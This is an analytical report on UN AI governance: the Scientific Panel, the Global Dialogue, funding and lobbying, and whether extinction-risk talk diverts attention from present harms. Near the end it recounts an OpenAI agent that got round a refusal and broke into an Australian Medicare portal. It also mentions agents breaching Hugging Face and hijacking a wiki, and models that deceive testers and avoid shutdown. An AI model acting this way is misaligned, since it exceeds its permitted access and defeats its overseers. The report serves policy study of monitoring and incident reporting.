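*Final Stretch, High Stakes* (June 2025), by Global Partners Digital, a British organisation that campaigns for human rights online, describes how the text changed. The first revision proposed an independent committee to help select the Panel's members and opened the whole Dialogue to companies, researchers and campaigners. The second revision gave governments more control over the selection, limited these groups to a single plenary segment, and restricted both bodies to non-military AI. It strengthened some of the language on human rights, but had no clear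 links to the UN human rights office or to the procedures through which the UN reviews states' records.

The G77 and China said they could not support this draft, for different reasons. They wanted the new institutions to prioritize helping developing countries shape their own AI policies, laws and regulations. They also insisted that member states come first in governing AI. Global Partners Digital noted that this left little room for civil society.

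Rights groups lost ground in these negotiations to governments that wanted to keep control, some of them from the South. Global Partners Digital complained about the selection of members, the shortened role for outsiders, the military exclusion and the missing links to human rights bodies. It did not complain that extinction or loss of control had taken up space in the text, though it would have had good reason to if they had. Its account is an advocate's summary, and a line-by-line comparison of the drafts would be better evidence.

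Under the resolution the Assembly adopted that August, the Panel is to assess existing research on AI's "opportunities, risks, and impacts" and help improve capacity-building, meaning support for countries' skills, institutions and equipment. A South Centre policy brief from May 2026 lists the subjects assigned to the Dialogue: safe and secure AI systems, capacity-building, social and cultural effects, compatible rules, human rights, human oversight and open-source software. Extinction is not a separate subject, though loss of control could come up under safety or oversight.

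The non-military limit remained in place and prevents the Panel from assessing autonomous weapons, which are among the clearest present dangers and which Ecuador, Ghana and Pakistan had all raised in the Security Council. According to the United Nations, the Panel also reads the limit as excluding chemical and biological misuse as far as it concerns the military. The limit therefore excludes part of a catastrophic risk as well as a present one, and nothing in these accounts suggests that fear of extinction motivated it.

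### What the Scientific Panel wrote

The General Assembly approved the Panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions. Eighteen are from developing countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, counting Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and two more are from China. Some of them work in the North, such as Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal, who is at Princeton University. The members cover many fields besides the safety of advanced AI. Sonia Livingstone, for example, studies children's rights online, and Vukosi Marivate works on software for African languages.

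In April, before the Panel had published anything, *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (Danish, 2026) set out what developing countries needed from it. Danish, a programme officer at the South Centre writing in a personal capacity, made three main requests. He asked the Panel to study who gains and who loses from AI, and to estimate the value of the data that companies take from the South. He also asked it to examine how countries get access to AI models, who pays for data centres, and how to share benefits and transfer technology. Finally, he asked it to map the many forums that discuss AI rules, to see whether they represent Southern priorities. He mentioned safety as one subject of those forums, but did not ask about loss of control or extinction.

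The preliminary report of July 2026 met part of each request. One section explains why access to AI is not enough unless countries also have the skills, institutions and computing power to influence it. The report calls the distribution of AI's economic gains "the unresolved core question". It lists the summits and standards bodies where governments and companies already meet, and finds them "thematic, partial and ad hoc". But it does not estimate the value of the South's data, and it identifies the supply chain, from mining and data labelling to the disposal of old hardware, as one of the gaps in the evidence.

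The Panel also explains why there is so little evidence about the South. Most research on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking settings, and economists have concentrated on large firms and formal jobs. Because the Panel's job is to assess existing research, its findings have the same gaps. Market traders in Ghana, for example, may be missing from its economic findings because nobody has studied them, regardless of how much space the Panel gives to runaway AI.

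It has few pages on runaway AI. In the main text, from the executive summary to the next steps, "human rights" appears 18 times, "loss of control" five times and "catastrophic" twice. "Existential" and "extinction" do not appear. The count includes headings, one hyphenated "loss-of-control", and names such as the European Court of Human Rights, but excludes the contents page and the references.

Counting how often a term appears is a crude measure, because the Panel can discuss a danger without naming it. For example, it warns that AI models deceive their testers and have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. These warnings are about loss of control, whether or not they use the term. Comparing the space each subject gets helps a little. The section on capacity has about 600 words, and the first of the sections on human rights has about 430, leaving out a separate feature on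 deaths linked to chatbots. The paragraph headed "Loss of control" has 84. Adding the passages on deception and oversight would bring the loss-of-control figure to several hundred, but these counts also leave out further sections on human rights, culture and children.

None of the ten short features on particular topics is mainly about loss of control. The closest describes models that find weaknesses in software, which could help both attackers and defenders. Another reports that machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". These choices suggest that the panel was not preoccupied with extinction.

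These figures don't rule out diversion, because nobody knows what the Panel would have written without the warnings of 2023. But they make a large diversion in this text hard to believe. Bengio, the best-known scientist at the UN to warn about loss of control, was one of the Panel's two chairs, yet the subject takes up a small part of the text.

The publicity, by contrast, gave editors a choice of two themes. In the United Nations press release, Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause "catastrophic harm", while Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for technology, spoke of displaced workers, widening inequality and communities dependent on systems designed without them in mind. Shein (2026), in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*, chose the first theme, and Rudaw, a Kurdish news network in Iraq, opened its story with the lack of any guarantee of human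 control. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, from a Nigerian press-freedom organisation, opened with unequal benefits. Readers of these three stories could form very different ideas of the same document. If Hoes and Gilardi are right, the alarming headlines probably did not make people less worried about inequality, but they may still have kept many from learning what the Panel found about it.

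The most suggestive evidence that the Panel's attention was diverted from present harms came after July. In the preliminary report, the Panel planned short briefs on pressing issues, including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of rules. Before covering any of these, it devoted its first brief, in September, to a loss-of-control incident involving the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

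The Panel had said that its list was incomplete and that it would respond to issues as they arose, and an escape by hundreds of agents was such an issue. Emergencies often delay routine work without replacing it. The delay will have done little harm if the briefs on the environment and child safety appear in the next year. But if they never appear, or if new incidents keep delaying them, critics will have a much better example of diversion than any they offered in 2024.

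### What happened in Geneva

The Global Dialogue organised its first session, in July 2026, around four themes: the opportunities and effects of AI; capacity-building and access; safe, secure and trustworthy AI; and human rights. At least two of these themes were devoted entirely to subjects that critics say talk of extinction displaces. Loss of control came under the third theme, along with technical standards, deepfakes and other safety questions.

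In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil-society coalitions found the discussion of human rights "uneven" across the themes and said women and Indigenous peoples were among those underrepresented. They wanted the next session to name AI's environmental footprint. They also asked for help with visas, particularly for people from the Global South, who may miss a meeting because a consulate has not processed their papers.

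The coalitions did not blame any of this on talk of extinction. They objected instead to the focus on development, criticising the "hype of AI as a game-changer for development" and asking governments to treat AI as a human rights issue "rather than solely a developmental one". Access Now had made much the same complaint in 2024. For these groups, ministers' requests for data centres may take more attention from present harms than scientists' warnings about extinction do.

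The coalitions' list of proposed prohibitions also includes both biometric mass surveillance and AI that worsens chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. They probably would not have listed both if they thought that any mention of catastrophe came at the expense of rights. But five coalitions had to agree on the text, and some members may have been more hostile to the subject than the final version suggests.

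The UN's own publicity again gave catastrophe more prominence than the programme did. On the eve of the meeting, Kawamori interviewed the chairs of the Panel and the Dialogue for UN News in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*. Only one of the twelve printed answers, from Bengio, mentions the catastrophic harm in the headline. Most of the interview is about benefits, disinformation and unequal access. In one answer, the Estonian ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, says that developing countries fear falling too far behind to catch up.

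The clearest case of extinction risk taking up much of an agenda comes from outside the UN. At the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks were on subjects related to existential risk, and one was on democracy, human rights and fairness. *Attention on existential risk from AI* counts this as some evidence that attention was diverted from present harms. The British organisers had said that other international bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. That division of work is reasonable if those bodies exist and have influence, but many Southern countries had no seat in the main ones outside the UN.

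The emphasis did not last. When India hosted the summit in February 2026, the final declaration had seven themes, and safety was confined to one, "secure and trusted AI". The South Centre brief praised India for putting the South's concerns at the centre. The other themes included access to AI resources, economic growth, skills and science, so development again gained the most. Discrimination had no theme of its own, even though extinction was no longer competing with it for attention.

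### Speaking time

Nobody appears to have measured how UN speakers divide their time between extinction and present harms. Doing so is now much easier because the United Nations publishes automatic, machine-readable transcripts of many meetings and briefings. The transcripts are not official records and contain errors, but they are good enough for counting the minutes spent on each subject.

A researcher could sort each passage from the Security Council's meetings on AI since 2023 by subject, such as extinction and loss of control, weapons, rights, or access to technology. Two people should do this separately, since they will disagree about some passages. Bengio's remarks about chatbots that endanger distressed users, for instance, could go under more than one heading.

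The researcher should then follow the same delegations over time. If Ghana spent four minutes on terrorism and inequality in one meeting, and two in the next because it had begun to discuss runaway AI, that would support the diversion claim. If the total time spent on extinction rose only because the Council had invited more company heads, Ghana would have said as much as before, but its words would make up a smaller part of the meeting. Each guest also takes a place that a rights organisation might have had, though it would take invitation records or interviews with diplomats to find out whether anybody had proposed one.

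Existential risk took up only a small part of the speeches by Yi Zeng and Volker Türk, but two speakers whose warnings attracted attention are not a representative sample, so the general pattern could be different.

### Money and staff

*Attention on existential risk from AI* contains the only systematic comparison of funding, which ends in late 2023. The comparison covers grants from two American foundations, Ford and MacArthur, to three organisations that work on present harms. If talk of extinction had been drawing money away from this work, grants made after the warnings of spring 2023 should have been smaller.

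Grants to groups working on AI's present harms mostly grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, though they did not say over how many years.

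This is evidence against a sudden collapse in funding, but little else. Foundations take months to decide on a grant, so some of the money announced in August 2023 may reflect choices made before the warnings. All three recipients are American and well known, so the figures would miss a small organisation in Kampala that failed to get its first grant. The essay also gives no comparable figures for extinction-risk groups, so it cannot show whether they were growing faster, or whether work on present harms would have received more without them.

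The same essay applied a simple statistical model to Google searches. It estimated that rising interest in existential risk slightly increased searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and slightly reduced searches about copyright, while most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model assumes that nothing unmeasured influenced both kinds of search, which the author admits is unrealistic. For example, a big AI story could easily have led people to look up both subjects in the same week.

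The author also acknowledges that people who work on environmental problems such as habitat loss complain that climate change absorbs all the attention. This helps the critics, because defenders of extinction talk often say that nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting from other environmental problems. One environmental danger may therefore have diverted attention from another, even if many people consider the shift justified.

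No public UN budget seems to separate spending on extinction risk from spending on present harms. In its July report, the Panel thanks its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropic body) but gives no amounts. Of the nine rapporteurs named among the staff who helped, three came from UNESCO, two from the UN human rights office, two from the International Telecommunication Union, and one each from the UN's industrial development and peacekeeping bodies. None came from an institute that tests frontier models. This doesn't support the idea that the Panel's staff were preoccupied with extinction, although a person's employer is a poor guide to which paragraphs they worked on.

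The largest sum in the discussion is the $3 billion Global Fund for AI that Guterres called for in New Delhi in February 2026, to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. The fund will help nobody until governments or companies pay into it. If they refuse, a critic who blames talk of extinction would still need to show that they spent the money on extinction risk instead, because they might equally have spent it on their own data centres or not at all.

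The UN human rights office may be the best place to look for a real loss. The coalitions in Geneva asked that it get enough money to monitor AI-related harms and advise governments on human rights in the digital world. But the UN has been cutting budgets widely, partly because member states pay late, so a shortage there would have an obvious explanation other than talk of extinction. To show diversion, someone would have to find a grant or post that a funder had meant for work on surveillance or discrimination and then moved to frontier safety. No such case is publicly known, though few people outside the UN's finance offices would be able to notice one.

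## Whose interests does extinction-risk framing serve?

Warnings about extinction could benefit the people who give them even if they never take a grant away from a rights organisation. Critics argue that the warnings might advertise the product, win rules that keep competitors out, deflect blame for injuries that companies are causing now, or turn the beliefs of a few rich donors into policy. People often treat these charges as one, but each needs its own evidence. The charge about donors is also hard to reconcile with the one about advertising, because a donor who sincerely fears AI is not trying to sell it.

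### Danger as an advertisement

An executive who says that a product may soon outthink every expert is also telling investors that it is valuable. If the warnings were meant to attract investment, company heads would issue them when they needed money, describe the technology's power in general terms, and not disclose failures that made them look careless.

Some of the evidence is consistent with the claim that extinction-risk framing serves AI companies. When Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council in September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) values each company at close to $1 trillion. That spring, OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German website and turned it into a bulletin board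 for other agents. The Business Times reports that company officials knew about this for weeks without disclosing it.

On the other hand, Anthropic disclosed its fourth case of a model hacking outsiders' systems two weeks before the meeting, which was not good publicity. Türk and Yi Zeng give similar warnings and have no product to sell. Voters don't seem to find powerful AI attractive either. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) describes an industry-funded campaign whose advertisements discuss the economy and immigration, sometimes without mentioning AI. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Observers told him that the groups had noticed how unpopular the technology was.

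Investors may react differently from voters, so a company's warnings could help it with one group and hurt it with the other. Advertising is a plausible side benefit of the warnings, but a poor explanation of why companies make them.

### Rules that competitors cannot afford

Suppose every AI developer needed a licence that cost $10 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on the licence, while a start-up with $5 million in revenue could not afford one. The large company might therefore welcome the rule despite the cost. If companies talk about extinction to get rules like this, we would expect them to ask for licences, oppose exemptions for other developers, and donate to candidates who want strict rules.

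Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported in October 2023 that Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to license advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that few companies could meet the requirements for a license and that licensing would entrench those few. But Jack Clark of Anthropic had opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on catastrophic risks, argued that rules covering only frontier models would burden the richest companies and so help smaller ones.

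Who is right depends mostly on where the rules start to apply. An exempt start-up would need a licence once its models became capable enough, but by then it would probably have spent so much on chips that $10 million would not be its main obstacle.

OpenAI's latest proposals to Congress come closer to licensing than anything Altman asked of the UN. Stanciuc's (2026) *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that they include evaluation gates, or tests before a model's release. But NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* notes that OpenAI wanted the rules to cover only the handful of companies with the most powerful models, and to exempt open models. Open models, which anyone can download and adapt, are some of the cheapest competition OpenAI faces, so a company trying to shut out rivals would be unlikely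 to exempt them.

Critics close to the White House still accuse the companies of protecting their dominance. *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the White House's AI "czar", accusing Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", meaning an industry's control of its own regulators, through "fear-mongering". Amodei's lobbying in Washington for a ban on sending powerful Nvidia chips to China, reported in the same article, is a better example of a policy that could serve both safety and profit. Such a ban might slow dangerous development, and it would certainly slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Some of those competitors publish open models, which a poor country can run without an American company's permission.

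### What the companies did at home

Most of the industry's political money has gone toward opposing strict rules. Much of it passes through super PACs, American political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give to candidates directly. The largest in AI, Leading the Future, supports a single national set of rules, which its backers expect to be light. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that the group received $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, and $100 million tied to a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI. Campaign Legal Center puts all such gifts from AI companies and their leading figures at more than $180 million, so Leading the Future seems to have received over two-thirds of the total.

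Its main target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the state's RAISE Act, a law on catastrophic risks from frontier AI. By the spring it had spent $5.7 million on advertisements against him, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry's* (2026). This spending is hard to reconcile with the claim that the industry as a whole uses fear of catastrophe to get the laws it wants.

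Anthropic is on the other side and gave $20 million to Public First Action, which wants stricter rules. Amodei gave $1 million to the same network. Sledge calculates that the two networks together spent $21.3 million for or against Bores in a single primary. Anthropic supports tougher state laws in America, which broadly matches its request to the UN for common testing standards. It may also gain commercially from stricter rules, because it sells AI to businesses on a reputation for caution and its rivals could find the rules harder to meet.

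OpenAI's record is less consistent. The Korea Times reported that Altman told the Security Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Until that month, OpenAI had wanted Congress to make the rules instead of the states, though Congress had passed no general AI law. On 9 September the company endorsed four California bills, some of which it had lobbied against. Six days later, *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI's president was still helping to fund a super PAC that wanted to override state AI laws. OpenAI stresses that it is independent of the super PAC, although the company's global policy chief reportedly helped to conceive the group.

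Companies that play down extinction risk have interests too. Yann LeCun worked for Meta, which gave away open models, when he told the Security Council in 2024 that current AI posed no existential risk. According to the United Nations, he also asked governments not to hinder such models with regulation. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reported that Meta and IBM led a lobbying campaign that year against strict rules for frontier AI, and that its members included Nvidia.

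### Blame for present injuries

A company that wanted to escape blame would ask for rules about future catastrophes while resisting rules and lawsuits over harm it is causing today. Altman's and Amodei's requests to the UN partly fit this description. According to news agency reports, the requests covered weapons, testing, incidents and loss of control, but not discrimination or compensation for people AI has already harmed.

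The pattern does not hold in America. The California bills that OpenAI endorsed include protections for children who use chatbots as well as safeguards against biological threats. Leading the Future's non-profit affiliate opposes state regulation in general, including laws on present harms, and the campaign it belongs to hardly mentions AI to voters, let alone extinction.

Some people who lobby about extinction have tried to increase companies' responsibility. The Center for AI Policy, a small American non-profit, wanted developers to be liable for "severe harms". A company trying to avoid blame would be unlikely to propose this. But a family whose benefits stop because of a faulty program might get nothing from it, because one family's loss may not count as severe.

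Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico he thought Congress would act on AI only once before losing interest, and that a law about extinction would therefore use up the chance for a law about bias. Three years later, Congress had passed no general law on either, but it had passed the Take It Down Act of 2025, which addresses a present harm by requiring online platforms to remove intimate images, including deepfakes, posted without the subject's consent.

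Lobbying is a simpler explanation for the missing laws. In ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, lawmakers and lobbyists credited the industry's own lobbying for the lack of AI regulation. Moore (2026) reports in *AI Boom on K Street* that, by the consumer group Public Citizen's count, 3,570 people, or 26% of all registered federal lobbyists, were working on AI by 2025, mostly for corporate interests. Companies that employ so many lobbyists can resist rules about present harms without changing the subject to extinction.

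### The money behind the belief

If extinction-risk framing reflects the beliefs of wealthy funders, we would expect a few donors to supply much of its funding, their grants to have begun before most politicians took an interest, and groups that lose their support to struggle. All three are at least partly true in Washington.

AlgorithmWatch cites a Politico article for its claim that technology firms and investors fund longtermism. Borderlon's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* reported that the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety had each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of 2023, which is tiny by Washington's standards. Politico's October 2023 investigation reported the large sums, most of which come from Open Philanthropy, whose main funders are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

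| Recipient | Open Philanthropy grants that Politico listed | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $55 million by 2019, $42 million in 2021 | Research on technology and security |
| RAND, a think tank | $15.5 million in 2023 | AI risks ($5.5 million) and biosecurity ($10 million) |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million in 2022 | Organised the 2023 statement on extinction |
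| Horizon fellowship | Nearly $3 million in 2022 | Salaries for advisers in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks |

These grants total about $121 million over roughly five years, and some paid for work that had little to do with extinction. AI lobbying cost $130 million in 2025 alone, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). But money spent on a senator's adviser may achieve more than the same amount spent on advertising. Three senators who led work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow on AI or biosecurity. Horizon said it did not screen applicants for their beliefs. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2022 that the programme would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, and also that it valued ideological diversity.

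Moskovitz also had a financial interest, because he had invested in Anthropic in 2021. He promised to give any returns to charity. In 2025 he transferred the stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity, and that November Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. The transfer removes his personal profit but not every conflict of interest, since a charity with Anthropic shares has more to spend when their price rises.

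Donors do not always fund groups that warn of catastrophe. The Center for AI Policy had spent $483,720 on lobbying by early 2025, according to Legis1, a site that tracks Congress. Its director, Green-Lowe, later wrote that its traditional donors would no longer fund it and that it would close within 30 days without more money.

AlgorithmWatch's wording has become more accurate since 2024, because Anthropic's $20 million came directly from an AI company, while the donors in AlgorithmWatch's source were individuals with close ties to the industry. But the evidence is still about Washington, whereas AlgorithmWatch was criticising a UN report, and nobody has publicly traced a grant from these donors to the passages it disliked. Rich donors also support work on present harms, as the American foundations' 2023 pledge shows.

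### Is the framing Northern?

The companies and donors in this account are nearly all American, so the framing has strong Northern backing. Northern governments disagree about it, however, and the most powerful, the United States, is hostile. Its representative listed existential risks among the "dangers to progress" in 2025, and President Trump went further in September 2026. The Straits Times reported that he called AI's risks a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" and compared people who fear AI to people who had made false predictions about global warming. The next day Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" to control superintelligence, according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*.

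The United States has a clear interest in avoiding common limits on the pace of AI development. Trump said that his country was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay there, and the leading country has the most to lose from such limits. Kratsios also invited other countries to share in the benefits of the technology, which for most of them would mean buying it from American companies. But American interests had changed much less than the American government. The United States had the same companies in December 2024, when Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, told the Council that Washington was working on rules for AI and had helped launch an international network of safety institutes.

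France and Britain took the warnings seriously. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and to the early atomic age, and called for international regulation, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). France has a permanent seat on the Council but a far smaller share of frontier AI than America, so it has more influence over AI when the Council discusses it. France has been less keen on rules that affect its own industry. In 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, partly to protect the French developer Mistral.

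Miliband told the Council that the company heads were right to say they could not prevent a disaster alone. In the speech, published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, he also advertised Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. If governments require such tests, they will need the expertise that Britain already has.

China supports shared governance and has warned about losing control of AI since 2023, when its ambassador said the technology must not become a "runaway horse", as ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reported. In 2026 its new ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation and emergency procedures, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). He also attacked "digital hegemony" and told countries to promote open-source models, which ABC News describes as China's own approach. This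 position combines Bengio's worry about control with the South's complaint about exclusion. China would gain if common rules restrained the leading American developers and if developing countries adopted Chinese models.

Russia shares the South's suspicion of Northern rules. At the December 2024 meeting it warned against imposing "West-Led Rules, Norms", according to a headline in the United Nations summary. The following September its representative talked about lost jobs and said that AI would benefit rich economies more than poor ones, which could cause new conflicts. Many developing countries would agree. But Russia is also under Western sanctions, has no leading frontier company, and uses increasingly autonomous drones in Ukraine, so it has its own reasons to oppose rules that Western governments write.

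Concern about catastrophe also comes from the South. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, warned during the same week of meetings that hesitation today could become "tomorrow's catastrophe". A Southern minister who rejected the extinction warnings because they came from the North would be agreeing with the Northern government that most wants to avoid international limits on its companies.

### What a motive can prove

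Motives matter most when listeners have to rely on the speaker's word. Suppose a diplomat thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a serious danger of extinction. A company head then says that it does. The diplomat believes that this person would give the warning with a probability of 90% if the danger were real and 80% if it were not, because the warning is good for business. The new probability is:

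(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.11

The warning has raised the probability that the danger is real from 10% to only 11%. If a scientist with less to gain had a 90% chance of giving the same warning when the danger was real but only a 20% chance when it was not, that scientist's warning would raise the probability from 10% to 33%. A selfish motive can therefore make a warning nearly useless as evidence, but it does not make the danger less likely than it was before the warning.

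The same scepticism applies to people who deny the danger. Trump has an economic lead to protect, and LeCun's employer had open models to defend. Statements that damage the speaker deserve more trust, so Anthropic's admission that its models hacked outsiders deserves more weight than Amodei's forecast about geniuses in a data centre. Where outsiders can check the records, as with the Hugging Face breach, nobody has to judge the companies' motives.

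Sincere people can also have interests. Bengio helps run LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, and he asked the Security Council for much more research of that kind. This is no reason to dismiss him, since a scientist who fears a danger will naturally work on it and ask for help. But his sincerity does not settle whether his proposed licences are a good idea, because they could still protect OpenAI from a future competitor in Nairobi that could not afford the tests. To find out, a government would have to ask what the tests cost and which developers must take them.

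## Can the same rules address both kinds of harm?

The motives behind a rule don't determine whether it works, so each rule has to be judged by what it would do for someone who has been harmed. Two failures at Services Australia, which runs Australia's welfare payments and Medicare, its public health insurance scheme, make it possible to test rules this way. Under an earlier name, the agency ran Robodebt, which from 2015 to 2019 wrongly told hundreds of thousands of people to repay benefits. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into one of the agency's websites.

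Robodebt took benefits back rather than refusing them, but the people it hurt had much the same complaint as people wrongly refused. The agency divided a person's yearly income, taken from tax records, evenly across 26 fortnights. A student who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and lived on benefits, appeared to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, so the agency asked for some of her benefits back. A royal commission found in 2023 that this averaging did not comply with the Social Security Act, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. The calculation is so simple that Robodebt barely counts as AI, and a law on frontier models would not have covered it.

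### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, the agent turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where researchers look up totals for health spending and drug subsidies. According to OpenAI's later email to the agency, the agent found that it could run instructions on the server through the public page without a password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

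Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. The dates are in Australian time, and it was still 18 June in the United States when the agent got in.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
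| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness exists | 88 |
| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office | 92 |

KBIA's early report, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), dated the access to 18 July, but the tabled documents are better evidence.

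OpenAI's agent read files that the agency had not made public, which was a data-protection breach in the everyday sense but barely one in law. Data-protection law mostly covers personal information, and the government said the agent had not reached any. Australian privacy law also puts the duty to report a breach on the organisation that holds the data, not on an intruder such as OpenAI. The government may now extend that duty to AI companies that cause a breach, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

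The incident was also a failure of control. When the agent was refused, it looked for a way round the refusal. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, compared the data to something behind a low fence, which the agent had climbed although "it wasn't asked to". But this was not a loss of control in the strict sense, because nobody had noticed what the agent was doing, so nobody had tried and failed to shut it down.

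These two descriptions of the event call for different fixes. The government dealt with the breach by closing the portal and moving the data to more secure systems, but an agent that looks for ways around refusals can still try other websites.

### What a UN reporting rule would have changed

No UN rule requires developers to report such events, though Bengio, Altman and Amodei have all asked for some form of incident reporting. Suppose a rule had required developers to tell the affected government within 72 hours of discovering an intrusion, which TimesLIVE reports is the limit for firms under new Australian laws. OpenAI would have had to write by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. If the rule had also required every government to name a contact for urgent reports, it might have saved most of the nine days it took for the news to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office.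 At best, these requirements would have cut the 92 days to about 57.

The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, since a company cannot report what it has not found, but monitoring might have. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, OpenAI told the Australian parliament in October that it now monitors models in real time during training, and that this had allowed it to alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. A duty to monitor would therefore have done more than a duty to report. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face attack, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reported. If it had caught the agent in June, it would have had a warning weeks before that attack.

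Whether the same rules can address both kinds of harm also depends on what counts as an incident. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the about 18,000 posts agents wrote on a dormant German wiki fit neither category cleanly. A UN rule limited to serious harm might also have missed the Medicare breach, because Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called its direct effects minor. The Australian government's review suggested encouraging reports of near misses, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

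Australia could probably get a reporting law without the UN. OpenAI and Anthropic told its parliament that they would welcome one, and both were waiting for clearance of large data centres there, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. A country with less to offer AI companies would gain more from a UN rule. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The breached agency missed the intrusion despite having a round-the-clock security centre, so a health ministry with two technicians would probably miss one too. But the General Assembly could only recommend a UN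 reporting rule, and the United States could veto it in the Security Council.

A reporting rule would help the student with the false debt only if it treated wrong decisions as incidents and somebody knew that software had made the decision. Australia's information commissioner reviewed how agencies disclose automated decisions and found none good enough to call "better practice", according to IDM. Four agencies admitted using automation, and outside evidence suggested that two more did. A shared register is at least feasible, since the AI Incident Database, a public collection, lists both the Medicare breach and a scam in which criminals reportedly used AI to impersonate the same agency.

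### What the other rules would do

Independent audits could help in both cases, though the auditors would do different work. To protect the student, an auditor would compare a sample of debts with payslips and the law, and would soon find the averaging error. To test an agent, an auditor has to give it tasks that are easier to complete by breaking a rule. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argued in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (The Straits Times) that such tests should examine an agent's methods as well as its results. A test that checked only the answer about medical spending might have given the intruding agent a perfect score.

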